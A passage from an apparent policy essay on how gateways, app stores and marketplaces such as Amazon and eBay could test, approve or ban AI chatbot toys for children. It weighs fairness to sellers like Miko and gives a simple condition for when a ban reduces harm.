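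But a gateway has the same weakness as a provider, because the toy maker can leave it by changing a web address and a key. Easy switching is also its main attraction, and it would have to restrict this for a small group of customers while its competitors did not. It also cannot see the toy's box, its volume or the filter on the maker's server. A gateway may be most useful for reporting to marketplaces. A toy maker applying to Amazon could authorise its gateway to report any change of model automatically, and Amazon could ask makers without such an arrangement to accept more frequent tests.

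### App stores as enforcers

Many chatbot toys need a phone app to connect to Wi-Fi or to give parents control. Most families get these apps from Apple's or Google's store, so the two companies could refuse an app unless its toy had passed a safety test. Unlike a check by Amazon, this would cover toys that makers sell from their own websites. Apple and Google could also require tests for products without a toy, such as tutoring and companion apps, which the bans in California and New York do not cover.

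Both stores already review apps and have stricter rules for those aimed at children. Since November 2025, Apple has also required apps to disclose when they share personal data with outside AI companies and to ask permission first. Requiring children's apps to name their model in the same disclosure would be a small addition.

However, the stores' reviewers look at the app, and a toy maker can change the model on its server without submitting a new version. A store would therefore need the same notices and surprise tests as a marketplace. Removing an app also tends to affect new owners more than existing ones, since a phone that already has the app usually keeps it, and a toy that has joined the Wi-Fi may no longer need it. Some toys can work without an app store. FoloToy let owners choose Kumma's model through a web portal, and Android phones can install apps from elsewhere.

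### Opaque bans and careful makers

Giving marketplaces this power makes removal less fair to sellers. A legislature has to publish its ban and explain whom it covers, while Amazon can remove a company's main source of income under criteria the company has never seen. Amazon also makes the Echo Dot Kids, a talking speaker for children, so it decides which of its competitors' talking products its store can sell. The Digital Services Act gives sellers in the EU a statement of reasons and a way to complain, but American sellers rely mostly on their contract with the marketplace.

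Miko is the obvious company to raise this objection. Its toys were among those Amazon removed, although Miko told Giella that its robot does better than leading general-purpose models in the company's own child-safety tests and that PIRG's 2026 report named it as having the most consistent safety guardrails. Miko also has a kidSAFE+ COPPA certificate, and PIRG's researchers did find that the Miko 3 had improved.

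That evidence is weaker than it sounds. The company designed and ran its own benchmark, and the certificate is not mainly about conversation, because COPPA is the federal law on children's online privacy. Common Sense Media included the Miko 3 in its January 2026 tests and rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable". Still, if the Miko 3 is safer than the GoLabs panda, removing both gives neither company a reason to improve. Unlike eBay's ban, Amazon's system can treat the two toys differently, provided that Miko can apply, find out the standard for passing and appeal against a refusal. eBay may have chosen a ban because many of its sellers are private individuals, who could hardly commission a laboratory test of a second-hand robot.

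Buyers may also go elsewhere. Suppose a marketplace stops selling chatbot toys, a share *s* of its would-be buyers get one from another seller, and toys from those sellers cause *k* times as much harm on average. The ban reduces harm if

*s* × *k* < 1.

If toys sold elsewhere are twice as harmful, the ban helps as long as fewer than half of the buyers go elsewhere to get one. Many people who see a talking bear while shopping for Christmas presents will probably buy an ordinary bear instead, so a ban by both Amazon and eBay is likely to help at first. It would help less if other large platforms started offering cheaper toys from sellers nobody holds accountable. An approval scheme should lose fewer buyers to those sellers, because parents who want a talking toy could still buy a tested one from a shop they know.
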